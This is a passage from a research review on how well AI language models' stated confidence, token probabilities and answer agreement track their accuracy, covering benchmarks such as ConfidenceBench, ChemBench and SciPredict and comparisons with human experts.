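Sometimes a model answers but the software finds no confidence figure. Cacioli's software filled in 50 for 980 of GPT-oss-120B's 1,500 responses, and the first version of the paper reported an AUROC of 0.53, barely better than chance. Without the filled-in values, it was 0.80. Leaving such answers out can also distort the results if they are more often wrong than the rest. Sánchez had to omit 14 wrong answers from a chart of confidence on mistakes because they had no confidence figure.

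### ConfidenceBench

Another way to get enough mistakes is to write questions that models still often get wrong. ConfidenceBench, which ffrench-Constant and colleagues released in July 2026, has 200 private questions with four options each. The questions, which are not expert-level science, are split equally among moving objects, precise calculations, particular words in well-known texts, and practically unknowable facts, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a given day.

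Fifteen models answered each of the 200 questions three times and stated the probability that each answer was right. A volunteer also answered all the questions, with internet access and one minute per question. The table shows six of the models and the volunteer. The last column, calculated for this report, shows the Brier score each would get by always stating its overall accuracy as its confidence.

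| | Accuracy (%) | ECE | Brier score | Brier score at constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0 | 6.9 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7 | 8.6 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5 | 5.3 | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6 | 6.7 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0 | 9.6 | 0.145 | 0.214 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4 | 19.8 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
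| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3 | 34.4 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had better Brier scores than the volunteer, but the margin of 0.002 is smaller than the variation between each model's own runs, so this is effectively a tie. The volunteer had the lowest ECE and the largest improvement over constant confidence. The models' advantage in Brier score came from answering more questions correctly, not from confidence that better tracked which answers were right.

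One volunteer is a weak baseline. Another person, or the same person with five minutes per question, might have scored quite differently. The volunteer correctly answered 92% of the questions about moving objects but only 56% of the word questions, where a minute leaves little time to find the text.

Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most accurate model but not the best calibrated. Its Brier score was the same as Claude Opus 4.6's to three decimal places, but its smoothed calibration error was 11.5 points, compared with Opus's 5.9. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost the same accuracy, but their ECEs were 9.6 and 19.8.

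Five of the 15 models had worse Brier scores than the 0.1875 expected from random guessing at 25% confidence. ConfidenceBench scores refusals as such guesses, so those five would have been expected to do better by refusing every question. Most refusals were on the word questions, often because a model declined to reproduce copyrighted text. GPT-5 Nano refused most often, so the benchmark assigned the confidence for 18.7% of its responses.

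## How does the confidence of models compare with that of chemists?

ChemBench compares the accuracy of models and chemists, but only the models rated their confidence. A newer test, SciPredict, collected confidence ratings from both models and scientists. The scientists' ratings predicted which of their own answers were right much better than the models' ratings did, though there is little evidence on chemists in particular.

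### The chemists and their questions

Mirza, Alampara and colleagues (2025) built ChemBench, a set of 2,788 questions, and describe it in *A framework for evaluating the chemical knowledge and reasoning abilities*. They compiled 1,039 of the questions by hand, partly from university exams and exercise sheets, and generated the other 1,749 semi-automatically, mostly from chemical databases. At least two scientists besides the contributor reviewed each question.

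The chemists answered ChemBench-Mini, a smaller set of 236 questions that covers a wide range of topics and favours advanced questions. The 19 volunteers were colleagues invited by the team, according to the project leader's post *Behind the ChemBench Paper*. Of the 16 who described their background, 13 were PhD students with a master's degree, two were past their first postdoctoral job and one had a bachelor's degree. The human scores therefore mostly reflect the ability of PhD students rather than senior specialists.

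For some questions, the volunteers could use tools such as web search and ChemDraw, a program for drawing molecules. They could not consult other people or language models, and they could not skip a question.

The best model, OpenAI's o1-preview, got almost twice as many questions right as the best chemist. The gap between models and chemists varied greatly by topic. On questions from a German certification exam for selling dangerous chemicals, GPT-4 scored 71%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 61% and the chemists 3%. The chemists' score is far below that for blind guessing on four-option questions, so many of these questions presumably had several correct options. ChemBench gives no credit for finding only some of them. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, so these results are out of date.

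Models did badly on questions about nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), a technique used to determine a molecule's structure. When asked how many signals a compound would produce, o1-preview was right 22% of the time. The chemists saw a drawing of each molecule, while the models received only a line of text encoding its structure.

### How the models rated themselves

Mirza and colleagues asked some of the top-performing models to rate, from 1 to 5, their confidence that they could answer each question correctly. The prompt contained the question and any answer options, but no finished answer. In Humanity's Last Exam, models give their confidence after answering, so the two methods may measure different things.

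For some models, the ratings had no meaningful relationship with correctness. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's were better on average. Mirza and colleagues give two examples of misleading ratings, both about chemical safety:

- On the safety profiles of compounds, GPT-4 answered one question correctly and six incorrectly. It rated its confidence at 1 on the right answer and at 4 on average on the wrong ones.
- On hazard pictograms, the standard warning symbols on chemical labels, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average rating was 2.0 when it was right and 1.83 when it was wrong. The article does not give the number of questions, but an average of 1.83 requires at least six wrong answers.

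GPT-4's result comes from only seven questions, so it is weaker evidence of poor calibration than it looks. If the model's confidence ratings were unrelated to correctness, the one right answer would still have received the lowest rating about one time in seven. That answer may also have been a lucky guess, in which case a rating of 1 would be reasonable. The six wrong answers are better evidence, because their average rating of 4 out of 5 is hard to justify.

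Claude, by contrast, was not obviously overconfident, since its ratings were low whether it was right or wrong. But the ratings did little to separate right answers from wrong ones. If there were only six wrong answers, raising the rating of one of them by a single point would have erased the difference between the average ratings for right and wrong answers.

### What a five-point scale can show

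Researchers have to decide what probability each confidence rating from 1 to 5 stands for before they can calculate an ECE, an overconfidence gap or a Brier score. A model that always answers 3 and gets 55% of questions right is 5 points underconfident if the ratings stand for 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%, but 5 points overconfident if they stand for 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%.

The ratings can still separate right answers from wrong ones, since AUROC depends only on their order. But this separation is limited when a model gives most questions the same rating, because most comparisons between right and wrong answers are then ties.

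Mirza and colleagues call a model well calibrated if its accuracy rises with its confidence rating, which is a weaker requirement than the usual definition. Suppose one model is right 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of the time at the five confidence levels, and another is right 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% and 100% of the time. Both models count as well calibrated by this definition, although the first is wrong half the time even at its highest confidence.

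Comparing people with models on such a scale raises the same difficulty, because a cautious chemist's 3 could mean the same as a model's 5. Comparing how well their ratings separate right answers from wrong ones is fairer than comparing how high the ratings are.

### Did anyone record the chemists' confidence?

The ChemBench article reports confidence ratings only for models. Volunteers on the survey website, chem-bench, give their answers and background, and their score is the share they get right. They are told to make an educated guess if they don't know an answer, so a correct guess would be recorded the same way as a correct answer the chemist was certain of.

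In the university's press release, *Artificial intelligence in modern chemistry*, Körner nevertheless reports that the chemists sometimes admitted they could not answer with certainty, while the best models often gave wrong answers with great confidence. Körner adds that on NMR questions in particular, the chemists hesitated more often and questioned their own conclusions.

This is plausible, but the release gives no figures for it. Volunteers may have voiced doubts to the researchers or used the site's feedback button, but neither could be compared with a model's confidence rating from 1 to 5. ChemBench therefore shows that some models' confidence was a poor guide to whether their answers were correct, but not that chemists' confidence was a better one.

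### Scientists' ratings in SciPredict

Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison in *SciPredict*. They gave models and scientists descriptions of 405 real experiments in physics, biology and chemistry and asked them to predict the results. One chemistry task is to predict how three copper catalysts will affect the breakdown of hydrogen peroxide at 0°C and at 36°C. All the experiments come from papers published after March 2025, to reduce the chance that models had seen the results in training.

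Fifteen models took part, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, all since superseded. Separate experts answered questions in or near their own fields. About three-quarters of them had doctorates, and the published percentages fit a group of 39 people, 13 of them chemists. Models and experts both gave three ratings from 1 to 5:

- *confidence* that the prediction was right
- *difficulty* of the question
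- *feasibility* of predicting the result without running the experiment.

Experts answered correctly about 20% of the time, and models between 14% and 26% of the time. The experts' accuracy rose with their confidence. It also rose with the feasibility they reported, from about 5% at the lowest rating to about 80% at the highest. The models' accuracy stayed near 20% regardless of the confidence or feasibility they reported.

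The jump from 5% to 80% relates to the experts' ratings of feasibility, not their confidence. In one published response to a physics question, an expert called the result "very feasible" to predict but was only "somewhat confident" in the prediction. Sehwag and colleagues describe the experts as strongly calibrated, but neither scale uses probabilities, so this report describes the ratings as showing good discrimination instead.

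The highest feasibility rating must also have been fairly rare. Experts got about 82 of the 405 tasks right, so there can't have been more than about 100 tasks with that rating, on which their accuracy was 80%.

The table shows the chemistry results for four models that worked without extra background information.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Mean confidence | Mean difficulty | Mean feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
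| Gemini 3 Pro | 26.1 | 4.37 | 3.56 | 3.55 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 23.9 | 3.98 | 3.77 | 3.24 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 22.5 | 4.00 | 3.76 | 2.99 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.7 | 3.19 | 4.04 | 2.78 |

On the two readings of the scale described above, Gemini's mean confidence would be 84% or 87%, about 60 points above its accuracy. Claude Opus 4.5's would be 55% or 64%, which is 39 or 48 points above its accuracy.

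Part of the difference in confidence between models seems unrelated to accuracy. Over all 405 tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.1 were almost equally accurate, at 23% and 22%, but their mean confidence was 3.3 and 4.0. When Opus 4.5 received background facts that experts had selected, its chemistry accuracy rose by 7 points, but its mean confidence barely changed, from 3.19 to 3.20.

### How fair is the comparison?

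Sehwag and colleagues switched off web search for the models, but at least one expert seems to have consulted the literature, because the response to the physics question cites particular figures in earlier papers. An expert who finds a closely related result will tend both to rate the task as feasible and to answer it correctly. Some of the experts' advantage could therefore come from looking things up rather than from knowing the limits of their own knowledge.

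That can't easily explain why the experts' feasibility ratings also predicted which tasks the *models* would get right, and did so better than the models' own ratings. The experts had evidently recognised something about the tasks themselves. A researcher deciding whether to trust one of these models' predictions would have done better to ask a specialist, rather than the model, how predictable the experiment was.

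The models' results are flat partly because their ratings were spread unevenly across the scale. In the charts by Sehwag and colleagues, a single point represents anywhere from 0.2% of tasks (one task) to 95%. When a model gives nearly every task the same rating, too few tasks have other ratings to show a trend. Its ratings are then useless for choosing between predictions, but this is a different failure from being most confident when wrong.

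An AI judge also labelled 43.6% of the models' wrong answers as showing false certainty, which Sehwag and colleagues describe as a confidence rating of 4 or 5 for an incorrect prediction. The label doesn't seem to match the ratings. Gemini 3 Pro's mean confidence was 4.42 over all tasks, so it must have rated at least 71% of them 4 or 5. Even if those included every task it got right, it must also have given a 4 or 5 to about 60% of its wrong answers, but the judge flagged only 45% of them. The judge probably responded to the wording of the answers instead.

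The main problem for chemists is their low accuracy. They answered 8.8% of the chemistry tasks correctly, equivalent to 9 out of 102, which was lower than all 15 models. About 40% of SciPredict's questions are multiple-choice, with three or four options. If the same is true of the chemistry tasks, someone who guessed randomly on the multiple-choice questions and got everything else wrong would score about 10%.

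Nine right answers are too few to show how well chemists' confidence tracks their accuracy. The experts' other 73 right answers came from biology and physics, so the overall pattern mostly describes biologists and physicists. The volunteer in ConfidenceBench did state probabilities, but was only one person, and the questions were not expert-level science.

### Newer chemistry tests

Most recent chemistry benchmarks report only accuracy. In 2025, *Assessing the Chemical Intelligence of Large Language Models* introduced ChemIQ, a set of 816 short-answer questions on organic chemistry. OpenAI's o3-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 answered 50% to 57% of them correctly at their highest reasoning settings. GPT-5 later reached 70%, according to Blopig's *GPT-5 achieves state-of-the-art chemical intelligence*.

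GPT-5's results show why confidence ratings would be useful. It was nearly perfect in four of the eight question categories, but it got only three right on a set of 50 questions about two-dimensional NMR. If it had stated 70% confidence on every question, it would have had no overconfidence gap on the exam as a whole but a gap of 64 points on those 50. A chemist would want the model's confidence to drop on NMR questions, and an accuracy score can't be used to tell whether it does.

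*When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (2026) does report stated confidence in chemistry, although for a different task. The models judged answers to chemistry questions from a collection called RiceChem instead of answering the questions themselves. Two versions of an open Qwen3 model differed in whether they reasoned at length first:

| Version | Accuracy (%) | ECE | Brier score | Brier score at constant confidence |
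|---|---|---|---|---|
| With long reasoning | 77.5 | 14.2 | 0.187 | 0.174 |
| Without | 71.7 | 19.7 | 0.240 | 0.203 |

The last column, calculated for this report, shows the score each version would get by always stating its overall accuracy as its confidence. Long reasoning improved both accuracy and calibration, but both versions' stated confidence still scored worse than this constant would have. On two collections of short answers in the same study, the reasoning version had the higher ECE, so the improvement in calibration did not extend to every kind of grading.

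## Which is the better guide: token probabilities, stated confidence or agreement between repeated answers?

In most comparisons, agreement between repeated answers is better calibrated than stated confidence or token probabilities. It also takes the most computation, and it fails when a model makes the same mistake every time. Stated confidence needs only one answer and can separate right answers from wrong ones about as well. The probability a model gives its chosen option letter is often close to 100% even when the answer is wrong. Which measure ranks first can depend on how researchers read the token probabilities.

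### One question, four measures

Suppose a model answering a chemistry question has to pick which of four compounds has the carbonyl (C=O) bond that absorbs infrared light at the highest frequency: (A) propanone, (B) acetyl chloride, (C) ethyl acetate or (D) N,N-dimethylacetamide. It reasons for a few paragraphs and correctly chooses B. The percentages below are invented.

- *Token probability.* Just before the model writes its letter, software reads the probability of each possible next token. B has 93.1%, the other three letters have 1.9% between them, and the remaining 5% belongs to other text. Rescaling the four letters to add up to 100% gives B a probability of 98%.
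- *Stated confidence.* The prompt asks for a percentage, and the model writes 95%.
- *Agreement.* The model answers the question ten times from the beginning. It picks B seven times, A twice and C once, so agreement is 70%.
- *True-or-false check.* A new prompt shows the question with the proposed answer, acetyl chloride, and asks whether it is true or false. Software reads the probability of "True", here 90%. Researchers call this measure P(True).

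The first and third figures can differ this much because the letter's probability depends on the reasoning the model has already written. After several paragraphs in favour of B, the model is almost certain to write "B", but a fresh attempt may reason differently and end at A. If the model gave the letter without reasoning first, repeated attempts at the same prompt would normally produce B about 98% of the time, and the two measures would nearly match.

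If the model were right on 72% of questions with these figures, agreement would be the best calibrated of the four, but at 96% it would be stated confidence. Ten attempts also give only a rough estimate of agreement. If the model's true rate of choosing B is 70%, the share of B answers in ten attempts will typically be off by about 14 percentage points.

### Conflicting results from 2022 to 2024

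Kadavath and colleagues introduced the true-or-false check in 2022 in work on pretrained models, which have learned to continue text but have not yet been trained to act as chatbots. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense describe pretrained models as reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 showed that further training, including reinforcement learning from human feedback, had worsened the model's calibration.

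Kim and Kang (2026) recount in *Same Answer, Different Confidence* that later comparisons reached different conclusions. Tian and colleagues (2023) found stated confidence better calibrated than probabilities estimated by sampling answers. Xiong and colleagues (2024) found agreement among sampled answers better than stated confidence. These two results seem to conflict directly, because estimating a probability by sampling is close to measuring agreement. A third team found in 2024 that token probabilities were better than stated confidence on less common questions.

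### What happens to the option letter?

*Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026) examined the loss of calibration in far more models. It used option-letter probabilities from up to 20 open models on four multiple-choice sets, including GPQA, to compare pretrained versions with the chatbots and reasoning models built from them.

In many of the chatbots, though not Mistral's models, nearly all the probability had moved to a single answer letter on almost every question. Calibration error was also higher on GPQA than on MMLU, which mostly tests recall of facts.

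The reasoning models differed by developer. OpenAI's gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral settled on one option early in their reasoning, and their letter probabilities collapsed in the same way. The reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 covered several options at length, and their probabilities stayed more spread out. Müller and colleagues suspect that differences in training explain this, but the developers haven't published enough detail to test it.

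Assigning the same probability to every answer is worse than assigning inflated probabilities that still rank the answers usefully. A researcher can correct inflated probabilities, but if a model assigns 99.9% to every answer, no correction can recover the ranking.

The true-or-false check has the same weakness, since it also relies on token probabilities. Müller and colleagues found that many models gave "True" a probability near 100% whether or not the answer was correct. The check can still be better calibrated than the probability of the answer's text. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026), a small DeepSeek reasoning model was tested on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Its ECE was 32 to 34 points with the check, compared with 38 for the average probability of the answer's tokens. Both errors are too large for the probabilities to be useful without correction.

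Token probabilities are sometimes better calibrated than stated confidence. *Instinct vs. Reflection* (2026) compared the two on questions with images. GPT-4o mini's stated confidence had an ECE below 20 points, while its token probabilities reached 49 on AI2D, a set of questions about diagrams. For MiniCPM-V 2.6, a small open model, token probabilities did better on the harder MMMU-Pro, with an ECE of 26 compared with 37 for stated confidence.

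### How far can agreement be trusted?

Müller and colleagues also compared agreement, stated confidence and the true-or-false check on the same 685,000 responses from 12 models. Agreement was the only measure that was well calibrated across models and question sets. Stated confidence had no visible relationship with accuracy in the ordinary chatbots, though it did somewhat better in gpt-oss on GPQA.

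However, they showed the model one option at a time and asked ten times whether it was correct, rather than counting how often the model chose each letter, to avoid bias towards particular letters. They then scored each verdict as right or wrong, which makes a consistently wrong model look better. Suppose a model accepts the same wrong option every time and rejects the other three. Its answer to the question is wrong, but two of its four verdicts are right because it rejected two wrong options. A model that always agreed with itself and got half the questions right would be overconfident by 50 points on its answers but by only 25 on its verdicts.

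*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* measured agreement by counting answer letters directly and found much worse calibration. Members of a graduate computer science course ran GPT-4.1 models on GPQA Diamond, with 50 attempts per question. The table shows the accuracy of the most common answer and the average share of attempts that gave it.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Agreement (%) | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
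| GPT-4.1 nano | 40 | 76 | 36 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 52 | 82 | 30 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, prompted to reason step by step | 58 | 79 | 22 |
| GPT-4.1 | 48 | 89 | 41 |

The largest model's repeated answers agreed most often, but it was no more accurate than GPT-4.1 mini. When at least 80% of the largest model's attempts gave the same answer, that answer was wrong 48% of the time. On 28% of the questions, GPT-4.1 confidently repeated a wrong answer for every tester, even though each wrote their own prompts.

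Something about the test probably lowered the scores. In a smaller check on 48 of the questions, Claude Opus 4.7 got 58% right, whereas the older Claude Opus 4.6 has scored 91.3% on GPQA elsewhere. Shuffling the options cut GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy from 50% to 29%, close to blind guessing, which is a surprisingly large drop when the questions stay the same. If faulty prompts or answer keys caused some of this, the true calibration errors are smaller than the table suggests, and the errors shared by all the models would include some correct answers marked wrong.

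The shuffling test also showed that agreement can reflect an option's position instead of its content. GPT-4.1 mini's most common answer had the same content in all three orders on only 35% of the questions, and GPT-4.1's did on 56%. Both models chose D about 15% of the time, whichever option was there. When guessing, a model that avoids D will repeat an answer more often than one that guesses evenly.

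A model that guesses evenly among the options still produces some agreement by chance. If it answers a four-option question ten times, its most common answer will appear about 4.2 times on average. Agreement is then 42%, but that answer is right only 25% of the time. The probability of getting seven or more matching answers out of ten by guessing is about 1.4%, so the 70% in the chemistry example would be evidence that the model favours B, but not that B is correct.

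Wrong answers match by chance much less often when a question has no answer options. In *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) tested three small open models on factual questions of this kind and found that agreement was the best of the measures that require no training. In the example they plot, agreement followed accuracy closely but was still higher than it.

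### Can stated confidence and agreement be combined?

Stated confidence does much better on discrimination than on calibration. Del and colleagues, whose results for stated confidence appeared earlier, also measured agreement in the same three open reasoning models. They then averaged the two measures, which would give 82.5% in the chemistry example. The table shows the average AUROC on GPQA Diamond.

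| Attempts per question | Stated confidence | Agreement | Average of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | – | – |
| 2 | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| 8 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.82 |

A single stated percentage separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as agreement over eight attempts. Agreement does worse with fewer attempts, partly because two answers can only match or differ, so many right and wrong answers get the same score. Stated confidence can break those ties, which helps explain why averaging it with agreement works so well with only two attempts. Six more attempts raised the combined score by only about 0.02.

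These results don't contradict those of Müller and colleagues, who measured calibration and included ordinary chatbots as well as reasoning models.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* compared three measures on 50 GPQA questions with GPT-4.1 mini. The ECE was 30 points for agreement, 32 for stated confidence and 39 for the true-or-false check. A combined score, based on the average of each answer's ranks, had an ECE of 13. With so few questions, the differences between the individual measures could be due to chance. Stated confidence was missing for 11 of the questions because the software couldn't find a percentage in the responses.

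### When the comparison itself decides the winner

The probability of an answer's tokens depends on the text before them, so researchers must choose that text before comparing token probabilities with anything else. To test how much this choice matters, Kim and Kang kept each answer, its stated confidence and its mark as right or wrong the same, and changed only the prompt under which they read the token probabilities.

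Five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters each answered four question sets: trivia, science, common misconceptions and four MMLU subjects. This gave 20 pairings of a model with a question set. In the main experiment, the models wrote their own answers without seeing any options. The prompt asked for a best guess, as short as possible, and the probability that it was correct.

Kim and Kang then measured the probability of each answer in two main ways, after the original prompt that had produced it and after the question alone. The average token probability was 73% after the original prompt and only 15% after the question alone. A likely reason is that a model tends to answer a plain question in a full sentence, so a bare "carbon dioxide" is an improbable way to begin a reply even if the model's confidence in the fact is high.

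| Measure | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability after the plain question | 30.9 | 0.57 |
| Token probability after the original prompt | 30.8 | 0.76 |
| Stated confidence | 43.3 | 0.70 |

In the first row, token probabilities are worse than stated confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones, but in the second row they are better. The AUROC of the token probabilities rose in all 20 pairings, so the prompt must have changed how they rank the answers as well as the probabilities themselves.

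The average ECE hardly changed, but token probabilities were mostly too low after the plain question and too high after the original prompt. Within individual pairings, ECE often rose or fell a lot. The difference in ECE between stated confidence and token probabilities averaged 30 points in absolute value after the plain question, and changing the prompt moved that difference by an average of 29 points. The prompt changed which measure was better in 8 of the 20 pairings by ECE and in 8 by AUROC, counting only changes too large to be explained by chance.

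Kim and Kang next added the parts of the original prompt one at a time. Most of the improvement in AUROC came from telling the model to give only a short guess. Asking for a probability had almost no effect on the ranking. Two researchers whose prompts don't mention confidence could therefore still disagree about which measure is better.

The comparison also depends on how strictly answers are marked. When Kim and Kang required an exact match with the answer key, accuracy fell by about 11 points. With the plain question, this shifted the ECE comparison by 18 points in favour of token probabilities, because they had been too low and the drop in accuracy brought it closer to them. With the original prompt, both measures were already too high, so stricter marking worsened the calibration of both and the comparison barely changed. Different ways of calculating ECE changed the comparison by less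 than 3 points on average.

Changing the prompt has a much smaller effect in GPQA's multiple-choice format. Kim and Kang repeated the test on the science and MMLU questions with four lettered options, and both prompts told the model to reply with a letter. The change moved the ECE comparison by less than 6 points for four models, but by 34 and 15 points for Qwen3.5-9B. It never changed which measure had the better AUROC. The main result is therefore more of a concern for exact-match questions, like most of those in Humanity's Last Exam, than for GPQA.

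Larger models, up to 72 billion parameters, showed the same shift on short answers. The experiments did not include closed models or let models reason before answering, so the size of the effect in frontier models is unknown.

Stated confidence also had problems. When Kim and Kang gave the model an answer to rate, a correct answer received only 6 points more confidence on average than a plausible wrong one. On trivia questions, replacing an accepted variant spelling of a correct answer with the standard spelling raised confidence by 11 points. A model also rated its own wrong answer 4 points higher than another model's, although the prompt didn't say who had written either.

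Kim and Kang conclude that no prompt is a neutral baseline. They recommend reading token probabilities under the prompt used in practice, and reporting that prompt in full with the marking rule. They also recommend reporting AUROC beside ECE, with a margin of error for the difference between measures. A cut-off such as "check every answer below 80%" should not be reused with a different prompt, since the same answers had an average token probability of 15% under one prompt and 73% under another.

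### Learning from pairs of answers

Agreement would be cheaper if a model didn't have to answer every new question many times. Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, developed a method that needs two answers to each of a few hundred practice questions, and then only one answer to each new question. It does not need an answer key. The simplest version works as follows:

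1. The model answers each practice question twice.
2. Software records the token probability of the first answer, and whether the second answer matches it.
3. It finds how often the answers match at each level of token probability, with the rule that a higher probability can't lead to a lower confidence.
4. For a new question, the model answers once, and the software converts the token probability into the matching rate for that level.

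A single match or mismatch says little about one question, but the average over many questions is informative. If 100 practice answers have token probabilities near 98%, and the second answer matches the first in 71 cases, a new answer with a token probability of 98% gets a confidence of 71%. In symbols, let U be the original score, S the true chance that a second answer would match, and B the observed result, 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Then:

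E[B | U] = E[S | U]

At a given score, the average observed match equals the average true agreement, so the method doesn't need a precise measure of agreement for each question. A second version replaces the token probability with a score learned from the model's internal activations and trained on some of the practice questions.

Zollo and colleagues tested nine open reasoning models with up to 14 billion parameters on mathematics, trivia and school-level science. The table shows averages across 36 combinations of model and question set.

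| Measure | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability, whole response | 19.7 | 0.66 |
| Token probability, final answer only | 29.6 | 0.62 |
| Stated confidence | 26.8 | 0.64 |
| Agreement over 100 attempts | 9.0 | 0.84 |
| Pairs method, using token probabilities | 6.9 | 0.65 |
| Pairs method, using a learned score | 8.3 | 0.69 |

Token probabilities for the final answer had a higher calibration error than those for the whole response, as expected if long reasoning makes the answer almost inevitable. Stated confidence did badly even though Zollo and colleagues used the best of ten prompts to elicit it.

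The pairs method matched the calibration of 100 attempts with a small fraction of the computation, but it was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. The simple version can't separate them better than the token probabilities it starts from, and it can also fail on unfamiliar questions. When the practice questions came from one mathematics set and the new questions from another, the simple version's ECE was 14.0, compared with 10.1 for uncorrected token probabilities. The learned score did better, at 9.5.

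The method also has the main weakness of agreement. It is designed to predict whether a second answer would match the first, so it gives high confidence to mistakes the model repeats. The only science set in the test, SciQ, is far easier than GPQA, where repeated mistakes may matter more.

### Cost and access

Measuring agreement takes a lot of computation because the model has to reason through the question again for each attempt. The reasoning models that Müller and colleagues tested wrote an average of 4,194 tokens per response on GPQA. At that length, ten attempts at all 198 Diamond questions would take about 8.3 million tokens, compared with 0.8 million for one attempt.

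In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, stopping once the answers reached a consensus cut the number of attempts from 50 to about 20 on average, with the same error rate. Agreement was therefore useful for deciding when to stop, though it was a poor guide to whether the answer was right.

| Measure | What the model must write | What the user must see |
|---|---|---|
| Option letter | One answer | Token probabilities |
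| Stated confidence | One answer and a percentage | Text only |
| True-or-false check | One answer and a one-word verdict | Token probabilities |
| Agreement | Several full answers | Text only |
| Pairs method | Two answers per practice question, then one per new question | Text only in one version |

Anyone who runs an open model can read its token probabilities, but a closed model's are available only if the developer's API returns them. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* obtained them from GPT-4.1 mini, and *Instinct vs. Reflection* reports results based on them for GPT-4o mini. Both models are old, so these results don't establish that newer frontier models offer the same access, and none of these comparisons lists which current ones do.

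Stated confidence takes only a single response and no access to the model's internals, as *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* points out. For a chemist using a closed model, the choice is therefore often between asking for a percentage and paying for more attempts. The results from Del and colleagues suggest doing both, with two attempts and a percentage each time, but they tested only open models and did not measure whether the combined figure was calibrated.

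## Do models know their limits better in some sciences than in others?

There are too few published results to rank physics, chemistry and biology by how well models' confidence tracks their accuracy. On two hard multiple-choice exams, confidence tracks accuracy better in mathematics than in other subjects, partly because models get more of the mathematics questions right. On an easier exam, confidence was least informative in formal reasoning, which includes mathematics, and in natural science.

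### Results by subject

*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* breaks down accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) by subject, but it gives calibration error only for the whole exam and for the text-only questions. The GPQA results described earlier also combine biology, physics and chemistry. Going by the paper's percentages, HLE has about 1,025 questions in mathematics, 275 in biology and medicine, 225 in physics and 175 in chemistry.

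SuperGPQA has 26,529 multiple-choice questions from 285 graduate disciplines. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tested OpenAI's open model gpt-oss on 50 of these questions from each of 72 fields. Accuracy ranged from 21% in aquaculture to 77% in mathematics. The test did not measure calibration, so it doesn't show whether the model's confidence matched its accuracy better in some fields than in others.

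*I-CALM* (2026) measured the calibration of GPT-4o mini, now an old model, by subject on MMLU-Pro. Calibration was fairly consistent across most subjects. The main exceptions were law and engineering, where calibration error was notably higher.

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared mathematics with other subjects. It tested open models with 32 billion parameters on 1,000 mathematics questions and 1,000 non-mathematics questions from each of two benchmarks, SuperGPQA and MMLU-Pro. The table shows the SuperGPQA results for four of the six reasoning models. It omits QwQ and Qwen3 Thinking because their published figures are identical in every column, probably through a copying error.

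| Model | Maths: accuracy (%) | ECE | AUROC | Other: accuracy (%) | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen | 59.2 | 11.5 | 0.68 | 40.1 | 24.5 | 0.54 |
| OR1-Preview | 64.2 | 8.8 | 0.65 | 42.8 | 18.6 | 0.59 |
| GLM-Z1 | 66.9 | 11.2 | 0.63 | 40.2 | 32.7 | 0.57 |
| EXAONE-Deep | 57.1 | 20.5 | 0.65 | 30.9 | 39.6 | 0.54 |

Outside mathematics, accuracy was 19 to 27 points lower and calibration error was 10 to 22 points higher. Mean confidence can be no higher than the sum of accuracy and calibration error, and that sum fell by only 5 to 12 points. The models therefore seem to have lowered their confidence on the harder questions, but not by enough.

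The pattern in calibration error did not hold on MMLU-Pro. R1-Distill-Qwen and OR1-Preview had errors of 10.5 and 8.6 in mathematics, compared with 3.9 and 3.0 in other subjects. They got about 80% of the mathematics questions right, but their mean confidence on the other three sets was at most 73%, so they were probably underconfident in mathematics.

Discrimination is better evidence of a real advantage in mathematics, because it doesn't rise automatically with accuracy. Every model had a higher AUROC in mathematics on both exams. On MMLU-Pro, the four models in the table scored 0.78 to 0.84 in mathematics and 0.65 to 0.68 elsewhere.

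The multiple-choice format may account for some of this. Yoon and colleagues found that models without long reasoning tended to state 95% confidence when their own result was among the options, and 85% when it was missing and they picked the closest one. A result missing from the options is an obvious sign of a mistake, which exact-match questions don't provide, and it should be most common in calculations.

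Cacioli's MMLU test, with 250 questions in each subject group, found a different order. Mean AUROC was 0.75 in applied professional subjects such as law and medicine, and 0.66 in both natural science and formal reasoning. Differences in accuracy don't easily explain this, since models got the fewest questions right in the professional subjects.

But the groups are crude, because subjects within a group were no more alike than subjects from different groups, and the results don't separate physics, chemistry and biology. The order of the groups also holds only for the average model. When Cacioli randomly split each model's questions in half, the model's strengths and weaknesses in one half barely matched those in the other.

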